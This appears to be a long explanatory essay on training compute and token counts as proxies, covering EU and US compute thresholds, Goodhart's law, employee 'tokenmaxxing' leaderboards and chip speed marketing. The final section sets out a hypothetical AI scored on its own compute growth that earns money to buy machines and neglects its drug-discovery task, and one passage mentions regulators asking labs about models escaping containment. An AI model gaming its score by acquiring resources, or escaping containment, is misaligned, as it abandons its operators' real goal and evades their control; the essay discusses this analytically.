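Astra's two scores measure different things. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and the adapter to find out what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. Comparisons that mix the two are misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness.

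Tools have a similar effect outside puzzle games. OpenAI's o3 does significantly better with tools than without, and Anthropic's Claude Code makes a Claude model much better at programming by giving it access to files and other software. In such cases, developers mainly add design and integration, which are not naturally measured in FLOP.

### Would a complete count work?

Even if developers published every operation that contributed to a model, someone would still have to decide how to divide the operations that several models share. Counting Behemoth's whole training run toward each of its student models would make their totals add up to more compute than Meta used. Splitting it among them would make one student's total fall whenever Meta trained another, though the first student hadn't changed. The chain of contributing models can also be complicated. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek built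 an early version of R1 on V2.5, trained V3 partly on that version's output, and then built the released R1 on V3.

A plain sum would still value all operations equally. A natural improvement is to give each kind of compute a weight:

weighted total = w₁ × pre-training + w₂ × reasoning training + w₃ × teacher models + …

But nobody knows the weights, and a weighted sum may be the wrong way to combine the different kinds of compute. Reasoning training works well only on a strong base model, so its weight depends on how much pre-training came before. The weights would also change over time, as the GPT-5 example suggests. If researchers chose them to match benchmark scores, the total could be circular in the same way as effective compute.

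To estimate weights properly, researchers would need the FLOP of each stage for many models, a record of which other models contributed, and the number of tokens and the harness used in every test. They would also need experiments that vary one of these at a time. Ruiloba Portilla found the public data too sparse to tell whether the exchange rate between training and inference is changing, even though that rate involves only two of the quantities. Company-level figures are improving, and Epoch AI now estimates how many AI chips the main developers use, but each company's chips serve many models and customers.

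According to the joint article, training compute is still worth counting. Developers decide roughly how much to use before training starts, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and the measure means much the same at every company. The article also predicts that the developers that spend most on compute will keep producing the most capable models. It argues that the count can help identify models that deserve a closer look, provided that someone then tests what those models can do with the tools and thinking time that users will give them.

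## Compute thresholds in law

Several laws already use training compute to identify models that need closer scrutiny, so errors in this proxy for capability have legal consequences. A developer just above the compute threshold must test its models for dangerous abilities and report accidents, while a developer just below it may not have to.

### The European line

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Under *Article 51* (the European Commission's official text as of July 2026), a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes high-impact capabilities in any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

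Under the Act, compute is therefore evidence of capability, not its definition. The European Commission says the class is meant for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and a developer may try to show that its model doesn't.

Developers have to estimate their training compute before they start a large pre-training run. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of knowing that they will. They can then contest the classification with evidence about the model's capabilities, but the duties apply until the Commission accepts the argument. Good safeguards generally don't help their case, because safeguards manage a dangerous model's risk but don't remove it.

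Developers of models below the threshold don't have to notify anyone, but the Commission can still designate such a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

Developers of models in the class must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

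### American thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Companies training models above it had to tell the government about their training plans, describe how they protected the finished model and share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was only 10^23, so the drafters evidently thought that the same amount of compute could pose different risks in different fields.

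The order also covered computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in less than 12 days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

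New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version also set a $100 million cost threshold and covered a model distilled from a larger one if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

| Rule | Line | Further test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data | none | revoked January 2025 |
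| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | the Commission can add models below the line | enforceable since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | full duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | in force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 10^26 operations | $500 million in yearly revenue | takes effect January 2027 |

California counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. The European count also includes these stages, plus the compute used to generate synthetic training data that isn't publicly accessible. It excludes the compute used to train the model that generated the data.

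Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is well above the European threshold but well below the two American ones, which are ten times higher.

### What a filter has to get right

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute thresholds as an "initial filter", but they call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for large-scale harm.

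A filter can be useful without being accurate in every case. Suppose 1,000 containers arrive at a port and 20 of them hold contraband. A scanner that flags 50 containers, including 19 of those 20, works well because inspectors can open all 50. It does so even though 31 of the flagged containers hold no contraband and the scan doesn't show how much is in the others. A scanner that missed half of the 20 would not be acceptable. Estimating the weight of contraband in every container would require a much better instrument.

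The AI Act provides a remedy for both kinds of error, but it is less likely to correct the more serious one for a filter, which is missing a dangerous model. A company whose harmless model falls above the threshold has good reason to object, and it holds the evidence. But the developer of a dangerous model below the threshold has no reason to come forward, so the Commission or its panel has to identify the model without being notified.

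### The arguments for and against

Heim and Koessler first argue that risk rises with compute. More compute lowers a model's loss, lower loss tends to bring more capability, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it fails while many people rely on it. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, replies in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that this relationship is highly uncertain and changing fast. She points out that Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters.

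That example is weaker than it looks, because the thresholds are based on compute, not parameters. Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion, so by the 6ND formula Falcon took only about five times as much compute (3.8 × 10^24 FLOP against 7.2 × 10^23). Both are also below every general threshold in the table. Still, the newer model beat an older one trained with about five times as much compute, and a fixed threshold doesn't adjust for a model's age.

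Hooker also objects that some problems that worsen with model size, such as toxic text and leaks of private data, appear far below 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler can largely accept this, because they want thresholds only for risks of large-scale harm. They say that most requirements in a full set of AI rules shouldn't depend on training compute.

Their claim that compute is easy to measure has held up less well. They concede that there was no standard method, but think the details hardly matter when compute for the largest runs grows fourfold a year. That argument works for a 20% discrepancy, but not for the 18-fold gap between the two counts for DeepSeek-V3. Counting all its parameters puts the model at six times the European threshold, while the usual count puts it at a third of the threshold. Hooker had warned that laws which don't specify how to count FLOP are open to manipulation. The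 Commission has since published guidelines with two methods, one based on the model's architecture and one on the hardware used.

Heim and Koessler also advised counting only pre-training compute, since fine-tuning usually added about 1%, and at most 14% in the cases they knew. Reasoning training has made it safer to count both, as the EU does, although the EU's total still leaves out the compute a model uses when it answers.

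The clearest advantage of compute is that a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model until it exists. Heim and Koessler accept that capability tests, risk estimates and effective compute are all better proxies for risk, but reject them as a first filter because they are hard to obtain or arrive too late. Hooker objects that developers can't predict which abilities will appear at a given scale, so they can know a model's training FLOP early without knowing how dangerous it will be. That is true, but a regulator that only needs to know which developers to contact doesn't need to predict a model's abilities.

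Outsiders can in principle verify compute without seeing the developer's trade secrets, for example through the cloud company that rents out the chips, but the EU mostly relies on what developers report. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament, and researchers including Stuart Russell. They complain that the most demanding duties depend on self-declaration and ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

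Heim and Koessler further argue that compute thresholds are hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute will normally get a weaker model. This holds if methods stay the same. But every counting rule also gives developers a reason to stay just under the threshold and to move work into whatever the count leaves out. For instance, help from an existing model adds less to the European total than the same improvement achieved through longer training. Hooker cites Goodhart's law on this point. The Commission's power to designate models partly addresses the problem, since it depends on capabilities and impact, which don't change with how compute is counted.

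Finally, compute tracks cost, so a threshold spares small companies. At the speed Meta's chips achieved, about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s each, the European line works out at

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 7 million chip-hours

or about $14 million at $2 an hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed for its own training. Reaching 10^26 would cost about $140 million. A moderately well-funded start-up can therefore cross the European line, and the price falls as chips improve. California's revenue test protects small companies more reliably. It has nothing to do with capability, though, and a small company with a very dangerous model escapes the fuller duties.

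Hooker also objects that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. No model in use in 2024 met the American threshold, so the order was a precaution against abilities that nobody had yet seen. Heim and Koessler agree that the right level is very uncertain. A somewhat arbitrary threshold can still work as a filter, but only if few models of concern fall just below it.

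### Models on both sides of the line

Some very capable models do sit there. The table below compares five models by published scores on the science test GPQA Diamond.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | European line | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 2 × 10^25 | above | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | above | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | below | 59% |
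| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | about 3.9 × 10^24 | below | 72% |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | about 5.9 × 10^24 | below | 88% |

All three models below the threshold outscore both models above it. The GPT-4 figure is an outside estimate. The R1 figure is V3's pre-training compute plus Epoch AI's estimate for the reasoning training, which may be too high. The Kimi figure assumes 32 billion active parameters and about 30.5 trillion tokens, the total Moonshot AI reports for K2 and the further training that produced K2.5. It leaves out reasoning training, which would have to use about 70% as much compute as all the pre-training to put Kimi above the threshold.

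The comparison favours newer models, and the last two write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, but an attacker can use those advantages too. On release, DeepSeek's V3 outscored OpenAI's GPT-4o (48%), and R1 came close to o1 (77%). If the purpose of the class is to include models that match the most advanced ones, R1 was at least a plausible missed case in January 2025. A high score on science questions doesn't prove that R1 posed a systemic risk, and the Commission would need to look at more than one benchmark before designating it.

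Such misses shouldn't be surprising, given the spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found. It implies that about 22% of models trained with a third of 10^25 FLOP would do as well as a typical model trained with 10^25 FLOP by the same company in the same period. At 10^24 FLOP, the share falls to about 6%. Improvements over time and differences between companies raise both figures.

The 10^25 FLOP threshold is a more reliable filter for the largest models. Training compute for frontier models has grown so much since 2023 that the largest runs of the leading American companies far exceed the threshold, and no plausible dispute over how to count compute would bring them under it. The threshold is least reliable for efficient models a little behind the frontier, many of which anyone can download.

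### How many models are above it

Published counts of models above the EU AI Act's systemic risk threshold conflict. Tech Jack Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* attributes its count to an Epoch AI report of April 2026. A month later, Tech Jack Solutions' *Models Above EU AI Act Systemic Risk Threshold Have More Than Doubled* (2026) gave a count of over 30, citing Epoch AI through another outlet. The count is unlikely to have more than doubled in a month. The later article also gives a growth rate for training compute of 44-fold a year, whereas Epoch AI's estimate for frontier language models is fivefold.

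The most likely explanation is a mix-up between models and companies. In June 2025, Epoch AI counted over 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers. If so, the "over 30" figure was already a year old in May 2026, and the true number is now higher. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the coming months. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would be above it by the end of 2028.

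The legal count will be lower than a count of product names. The European Commission treats every version a developer makes from the same large pre-training run as one model, partly because nobody has found a good boundary between an update and a new model. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 would therefore count as one model, although their scores on GPQA Diamond are 13 points apart. Models not offered in the EU don't count, and those on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which would be a better basis for a count than outsiders' estimates.

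A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, and the original model is in the systemic-risk class, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek used about that much to train all of V3, so few companies that only adapt someone else's model will reach it.

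### Which way the line should move

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. It doesn't specify whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. Bertuzzi reports that experts and EU governments had urged an update by April 2026, and that the Commission had not committed to one.

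Heim and Koessler see reasons to move a compute threshold in either direction. Better algorithms let developers reach a dangerous ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Regulators might instead raise it because cheaper compute brings more and smaller companies over it, or because experience may show that the models just above it are fairly harmless.

The two aims diverge quickly. Suppose 10^25 FLOP was the right threshold when EU lawmakers agreed on it in December 2023. Over the next three years, algorithmic progress, cautiously estimated at threefold a year, would cut the compute needed for the same capability by a factor of 27 (3^3). Frontier training compute, growing fivefold a year, would increase by a factor of 125 (5^3).

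| Purpose of the line | Where it would be after three years |
|---|---|
| Catch every model as capable as those at the 2023 line | 4 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Stay at the same distance from the frontier | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP |

The two results differ by a factor of more than 3,000. The lower one is close to 10^23, the level at which the Commission's guidelines start to treat a model as general-purpose, so it would put a large share of general-purpose models in the strictest class. The Act's comparison with "the most advanced models" supports the higher figure, but its provisions on weapons and cyberattacks support the lower one, because a given level of help to an attacker doesn't become harmless when better models exist. Society may get better at defending itself, which would justify some increase in the threshold, but nobody can express that improvement in FLOP.

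Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts to a percentile of the models released each year, combined with an index of several measures instead of compute alone. This would keep the number of regulated models manageable. However, a developer planning a run in January can't know where that year's percentile will fall, so the proposal loses much of compute's advantage in timing. A percentile threshold would also cover the same share of models whether all of them are dangerous or none are.

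The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published six outside studies on these questions in October 2025. In the study on compute, published in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend regular reviews of the threshold, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. They also propose that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to pre-training, and ask for a clearer rule on how certain a developer must be that it will exceed the threshold. Heim co-wrote the study, so it isn't independent support for his earlier paper.

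Other studies in the collection look for alternatives to counting compute. One proposes a way to identify high-impact capabilities directly, and another would use the change in a modified model's behaviour to decide whether it is a new model. Critics of the current threshold want something similar. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects that a one-dimensional compute threshold departs from the Act's original principle of technological neutrality, under which the rules depend on a system's purpose and not on how it was built. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, accepts compute as an imperfect proxy for now but proposes an optional route based on capabilities. It acknowledges that benchmarks don't yet offer legal certainty, because models soon reach the top scores and there is no standard way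 to run the tests.

The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in the official text of July 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, dated 25 November 2026, reports the first enforcement actions but no new threshold and no designation of a model below the existing one. The panel had contributed questions to the Commission's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The questions, none of which can be answered with a FLOP count, covered every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed.

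### Counting users

Another of the six studies proposes a model's reach as a criterion for systemic risk. Under the Act, the Commission can already consider the number of registered users when deciding whether to designate a model. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

The EU already uses such counts in a different law, the Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on online services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the Commission placed ChatGPT in that group as a very large search engine in August 2026. *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (Search Engine Journal, 2026) gives OpenAI's own figure of about 159.1 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's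 search function, three and a half times the threshold.

Reach, or the number of people who use a model, is an even worse measure of capability than compute. A mediocre model can have a hundred million users, and a model that helps design a weapon is dangerous even if only one person uses it. User counts also describe a service rather than a model. ChatGPT, for example, has offered several models at once. Nobody has a reliable count of users for models that people download and run on their own computers.

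Even so, the number of users affects risk in a way that compute doesn't measure, because a flaw in a popular model affects everyone who relies on it. Heim and Koessler suggest using compute to identify the most capable models early and user numbers to identify the most widely used ones later. This combination would probably have caught DeepSeek-R1, though only after people were already using it. Its training compute was below the European threshold, but DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's US download chart within about a week of the model's release.

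## What happens when resource use becomes the target

A developer that wants to avoid the strictest legal duties has a reason to keep its count of training compute low. Others benefit from a high count. Chip makers advertise operations per second, and in 2026 some large companies ranked employees by how many tokens their AI tools processed. Chip makers and employees can both raise these numbers without improving what the numbers are supposed to indicate, so the counts may not be robust measures.

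In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A shorter version is better known: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

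### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Regressional failure can happen even when no one cheats, because picking the case with the highest proxy value also selects for whatever else raised that value. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidate is probably better than average but is unlikely to be the best.

Suppose a customer chooses among one company's models from a single period by training compute. If compute varies about tenfold among them, it accounts for about 19% of the variation in test scores, going by the figures of Mertens and colleagues. That is a correlation of √0.19, or about 0.44. A model two standard deviations above average in compute would then be expected to score only

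0.44 × 2 ≈ 0.9 standard deviations

above average. A customer who knows the correlation can lower their expectations to match, but Manheim and Garrabrant point out that nobody can avoid the effect with an imperfect proxy. A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that this isn't really what the original law was about.

Extremal failure happens when people push the proxy beyond the range in which they observed its link to the goal. For example, larger models were usually better while developers also increased the training data. A developer who kept enlarging the model alone would reach a limit, because that removes only one of the two penalties in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss. With their published constants, the lowest possible loss on Gopher's 300 billion training tokens is

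1.69 + 0 + 0.25 = 1.94

The first number is the loss of a perfect predictor, and the last is the penalty for limited data. The formula predicts about the same loss for Chinchilla, so an infinitely large Gopher would only match a model a quarter of the real Gopher's size. Other researchers have fitted different constants to the same data, but these change the value of the limit without removing it.

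In causal failure, someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this could happen with answer length. Better answers may be longer because they contain more information, but a model rewarded for length can write longer answers without adding information. Training compute and capability also rise together partly because companies with skilled researchers tend to have money for large runs. Giving a weaker team ten times as many chips would probably improve its model, but by less than a comparison between companies suggests, because its researchers would be no more skilled.

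Adversarial failure involves someone else with different aims. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India. The British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras and killed them to collect it. Similarly, a company could run pointless calculations on its chips to impress investors with its use of compute.

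Developers have had little reason to inflate the compute used in training runs, because they pay for it and want a good model in return. The risk is greater when one person pays for the resource and another gets the credit for using it.

### Ranking employees by tokens

Programmers increasingly use agents, AI systems that carry out long, multi-step tasks with little supervision. An agent processes text at every step, so it can use far more tokens than a person typing questions. A New York Times column from March 2026, reprinted in Deccan Herald, estimates that a student might use 10,000 tokens on an essay. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, told the columnist that one agent running continuously uses about 700 million tokens a week. Shortly before the column appeared, OpenAI's heaviest internal user processed 210 billion tokens in a week.

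Some employers took high token use as a sign of productivity, and driving up one's token count became known as "tokenmaxxing". The Information (2026) reported on 6 April that a Meta employee had built a leaderboard that ranked colleagues by token use and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". The leaderboard covered more than 85,000 people, who used about 60 trillion tokens in 30 days.

Later accounts of that report disagree about the top user. The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* has the person "averaging" 281 billion tokens, without giving a period. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, also writes "averaged" but works out the cost as if 281 billion were the total for the 30 days. Gizmodo reads it as a total as well. The two readings have very different implications:

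| If 281 billion was | Share of all Meta's tokens | Cost at $5 per million tokens | Agents running day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| the total for 30 days | 0.5% | $1.4 million | about 94 |
| the average for one day | 14% | $42 million | about 2,800 |

The last column uses Erdil's figure. A daily average would mean one person used a seventh of all the tokens on the leaderboard, at over nine times the rate of OpenAI's heaviest user. The total is much more plausible. The Week's *Tokenmaxxing* repeats a cost "in the hundreds or thousands of dollars", which is far too low on either reading.

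Estimates of the cost of all 60 trillion tokens also vary. Gergely Orosz's newsletter *The Pulse* gives a figure of $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, or about $15 per million tokens. At the $5 that Munis used, the total would be about $300 million. Orosz thinks Meta gets a discount but may still have paid over $100 million. The cost is hard to estimate partly because tokens aren't a uniform unit. AI companies charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads, and usually much less for text it has stored from an earlier step. Two employees with the same token count may therefore have used very different amounts of computation.

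Engineers at Meta told Orosz that many colleagues ran agents that used huge numbers of tokens for little or no result. They said anyone who looked at the top-ranked people's prompts could see that much of the work was throwaway. They also blamed careless AI-written code for some outages.

An engineer at Microsoft, which had its own leaderboard, admitted to padding their usage for fear of seeming to use too little AI. The engineer asked an agent questions that the documentation already answered, which took ten times as long as reading it, and had the agent build prototypes of features that nobody intended to finish. At Salesforce, a tool showed employees a minimum expected spend, at one point $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor, another coding tool. Some employees checked what their colleagues had spent and aimed slightly above the average, which a manager looking for suspiciously high totals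 wouldn't notice.

Amazon staff used an internal tool called MeshClaw to set agents to work on unnecessary tasks, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, which summarises a Financial Times report from May. Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and had begun to track their token use. Officially the counts didn't affect performance reviews, but one employee said managers looked at them anyway.

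Amazon shut down one leaderboard, KiroRank, on 29 May. It told Fortune (2026) that an employee-built trial version had reached only some staff, and that it discourages managers from measuring productivity by tokens. According to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*, senior vice president Dave Treadwell asked staff not to "use AI just for the sake of using AI". Amazon now tracks "normalized deployments", which heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* describes as a measure of how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code. This measure is closer to the goal, but developers may be able to raise it by splitting their work into more deployments.

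Almost all of this evidence comes from anonymous employees, and no company has published the share of tokens that went to waste. But at Meta, the average was about 700 million tokens per person over the 30 days. The top user had about 400 times that many, and few people would claim that anyone there did 400 times as much useful work as a typical colleague.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the proxy too far is useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm. They prove that which one applies depends on how often the gap between proxy and goal is very large. If huge gaps are fairly common, the highest proxy scores come mostly from the gap, and selecting for them can be counterproductive. Running needless agents would be a weak case if it only cost money and the money is ignored, but a strong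 one if it caused outages or slowed work.

Padding also affects outsiders who judge AI by how much people use it. Google said in 2025 that its models processed more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month. Meta's employees used about 5% of that amount, at least partly through other companies' models. Outsiders can't tell how much of their use was padding.

### The case for rewarding use

Some managers wanted more use for its own sake, at least for a while. People tend to keep working the way they always have. In *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026), Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, said most won't try something new without an incentive. He also called Amazon's leaderboard unhealthy, because people who succeed by using more of a resource will use more of it. Sonya Huang, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, thought everyone should be tokenmaxxing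 because AI would fundamentally change how people work.

If the goal is to get employees to experiment, a token count is a fairly direct measure of success. Orosz told the New York Times in March that leaderboards were a very cheap way to learn about new ways of working. A few weeks later, after talking to engineers who padded their counts, he saw very little reason to encourage the practice. He compared it to judging programmers by lines of code, which they can easily increase by writing code nobody needs. One engineer at Meta suspected that the company had wanted the usage as training data for its own coding models. If so, the leaderboard worked, although padded tasks might make poor training data.

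Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, defended high spending on tokens by pointing to its results. He said his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive". If that's accurate, the spending was worthwhile, because it doubled the cost of employing the engineer and raised output at least fivefold. But Bosworth chose his best engineer, who may have become a heavy user because they had more good ideas to try. Other people might not benefit as much from the same number of tokens.

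Shopify, an e-commerce company, had more success with a leaderboard it built in 2025. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, talked to the heaviest users about what they were doing, so anyone padding their usage risked embarrassment. The company could cut off access when spending jumped, which caught runaway agents. It later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. Thawar also found cost per token more informative, because the people with the highest figures had often done in-depth work. Shopify used the token count to decide whom to ask and relied on people to judge the work, much as a legal threshold can identify models for testing.

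Companies retreated mostly when they saw their bills. In June, The Information reported that Meta planned to limit employees' tokens as its AI costs reached billions of dollars. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) lists Uber and AT&T among the other companies with caps. Uber's cap was $1,500 a month per employee, according to *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026), and it came soon after an Uber executive said that AI wasn't producing clear productivity gains for the money.

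In ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026), Bain consultant Jue Wang says her clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month, a rate that would multiply them by 64 in a year. At $200 a month for each of 20,000 developers, a company already pays $4 million a month. Wang advises, among other things, using cheaper models for easy jobs such as writing emails, which can reduce computation without reducing the number of tokens used.

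By September, Meta had told engineers that it would no longer use token counts to evaluate their impact. Gizmodo's *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing* reports that the company was also encouraging them to try Hatch, an agent that uses more tokens than ordinary coding tools. Caps on token use can distort the counts too, since an employee close to the limit may do by hand what an agent would do better.

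### From code to finished software

Heavy use may produce less than it seems to, even when nobody is inflating it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, then tracked the effects from lines of code to finished releases. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that suggest the next line to agents that work on their own.

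| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Someone who judged the tools by lines of code would conclude that they had made developers 17 times as productive.

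The researchers' explanation is that people still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights,

output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × human effort^(−3))^(−1/3)

where everything starts at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26% unless people also put in more effort.

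The study measures who adopted the tools, not how many tokens they used, so it can't show what the leaderboards achieved. It is also observational, though the researchers tested their method on coding tools without AI and found no sign that adopters were already following a different trend. Releases are also an imperfect measure, because one release can contain much more than another. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and had no data on software that companies use internally, which is what many of Meta's and Amazon's programmers write.

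Across the four app marketplaces studied, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The additional apps may be poor, or customers may need more time to find them.

### Peak speeds and supercomputer rankings

Hardware makers have a similar reason to choose flattering figures. A chip can perform more operations per second when each number takes up fewer bits, so its advertised speed depends on the precision. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100, the chip Meta used for Llama 3.1, also gives speeds "with sparsity". These assume that two of every four numbers in one of the tables being multiplied are zero. The chip skips those multiplications, but the advertised speed still counts them.

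| One H100 chip | Trillion operations per second |
|---|---|
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3,958 |
| 16-bit, with sparsity | 1,979 |
| 16-bit, without sparsity | 989 |
| Achieved in training Llama 3.1 405B, at 16 bits | about 400 |
| 64-bit | 67 |

The chip's highest advertised speed is about ten times what Meta achieved in training and nearly 60 times what the chip offers for 64-bit scientific work.

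Comparisons between chip generations can be even more misleading. In March 2024, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed a chart of the company's chips becoming 1,000 times faster in eight years. It compared 19 trillion operations per second at 16 bits with 20,000 trillion at 4 bits. If halving the number of bits doubles the speed, the change in precision accounts for a factor of 4, and sparsity for another 2. The remaining speedup is about 130-fold, which is still very fast progress. Lower precision is also an advantage wherever a model works well with it. But a forecaster who took the 1,000-fold figure at face value would overestimate the new chips' speed at 16 bits by a factor of about eight.

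A standard test makes it harder to choose a flattering speed, but the result depends on the test. The TOP500 list has ranked supercomputers since 1993 by their speed on Linpack, which solves a huge set of equations at 64-bit precision. Every unknown can appear in every equation, so the chips can do many operations with each number they fetch from memory. In many scientific simulations, each equation involves only a few unknowns, and the chips spend most of their time waiting for data. Jack Dongarra, who helped create Linpack, later helped design a second test, HPCG, to represent such work. In June 2025 the results for three leading machines, in thousand trillion operations per second, were:

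| Supercomputer | Linpack | HPCG |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan (United States) | 1,742 | 17.4 |
| Frontier (United States) | 1,353 | 14.1 |
| Fugaku (Japan) | 442 | 16.0 |

Frontier was three times as fast as Fugaku on Linpack but slower on HPCG. On a third test, a version of Linpack that allows lower precision, El Capitan reached 16,700 petaflops, nearly a thousand times its HPCG result. A designer who cares mainly about the TOP500 has a reason to spend money on arithmetic units even when faster memory would help many users more.

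Training a language model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers at low precision, so HPCG would greatly understate how useful these machines are for AI. Ordinary Linpack would be a better measure, but it uses high precision that AI rarely needs. The TOP500 also leaves out most of the largest AI clusters, because their owners don't submit results.

### A system that collects machines

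In all these cases, a person inflated the count, but an AI system could do so too. A company might build a system to find new medicines and, because results take years, score it in the meantime on growth in its own compute and storage. Each month the system can use its machines to search for medicines, or it can use some of them to earn money online and buy more. Searching adds nothing to the score, so a system that maximises the score uses just enough machines to keep earning and leaves the rest switched off. If it doubles its hardware every month, after a year it will have 4,096 times as much and will have found no medicines.

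The score does show considerable ability to act in the world, because to grow that fast the system has to find customers, offer something they will pay for and manage a large budget. If the company had given it the machines, the score would only show the size of the company's budget. But the score doesn't show that the system is good at finding medicines, or that it is trying to find them.

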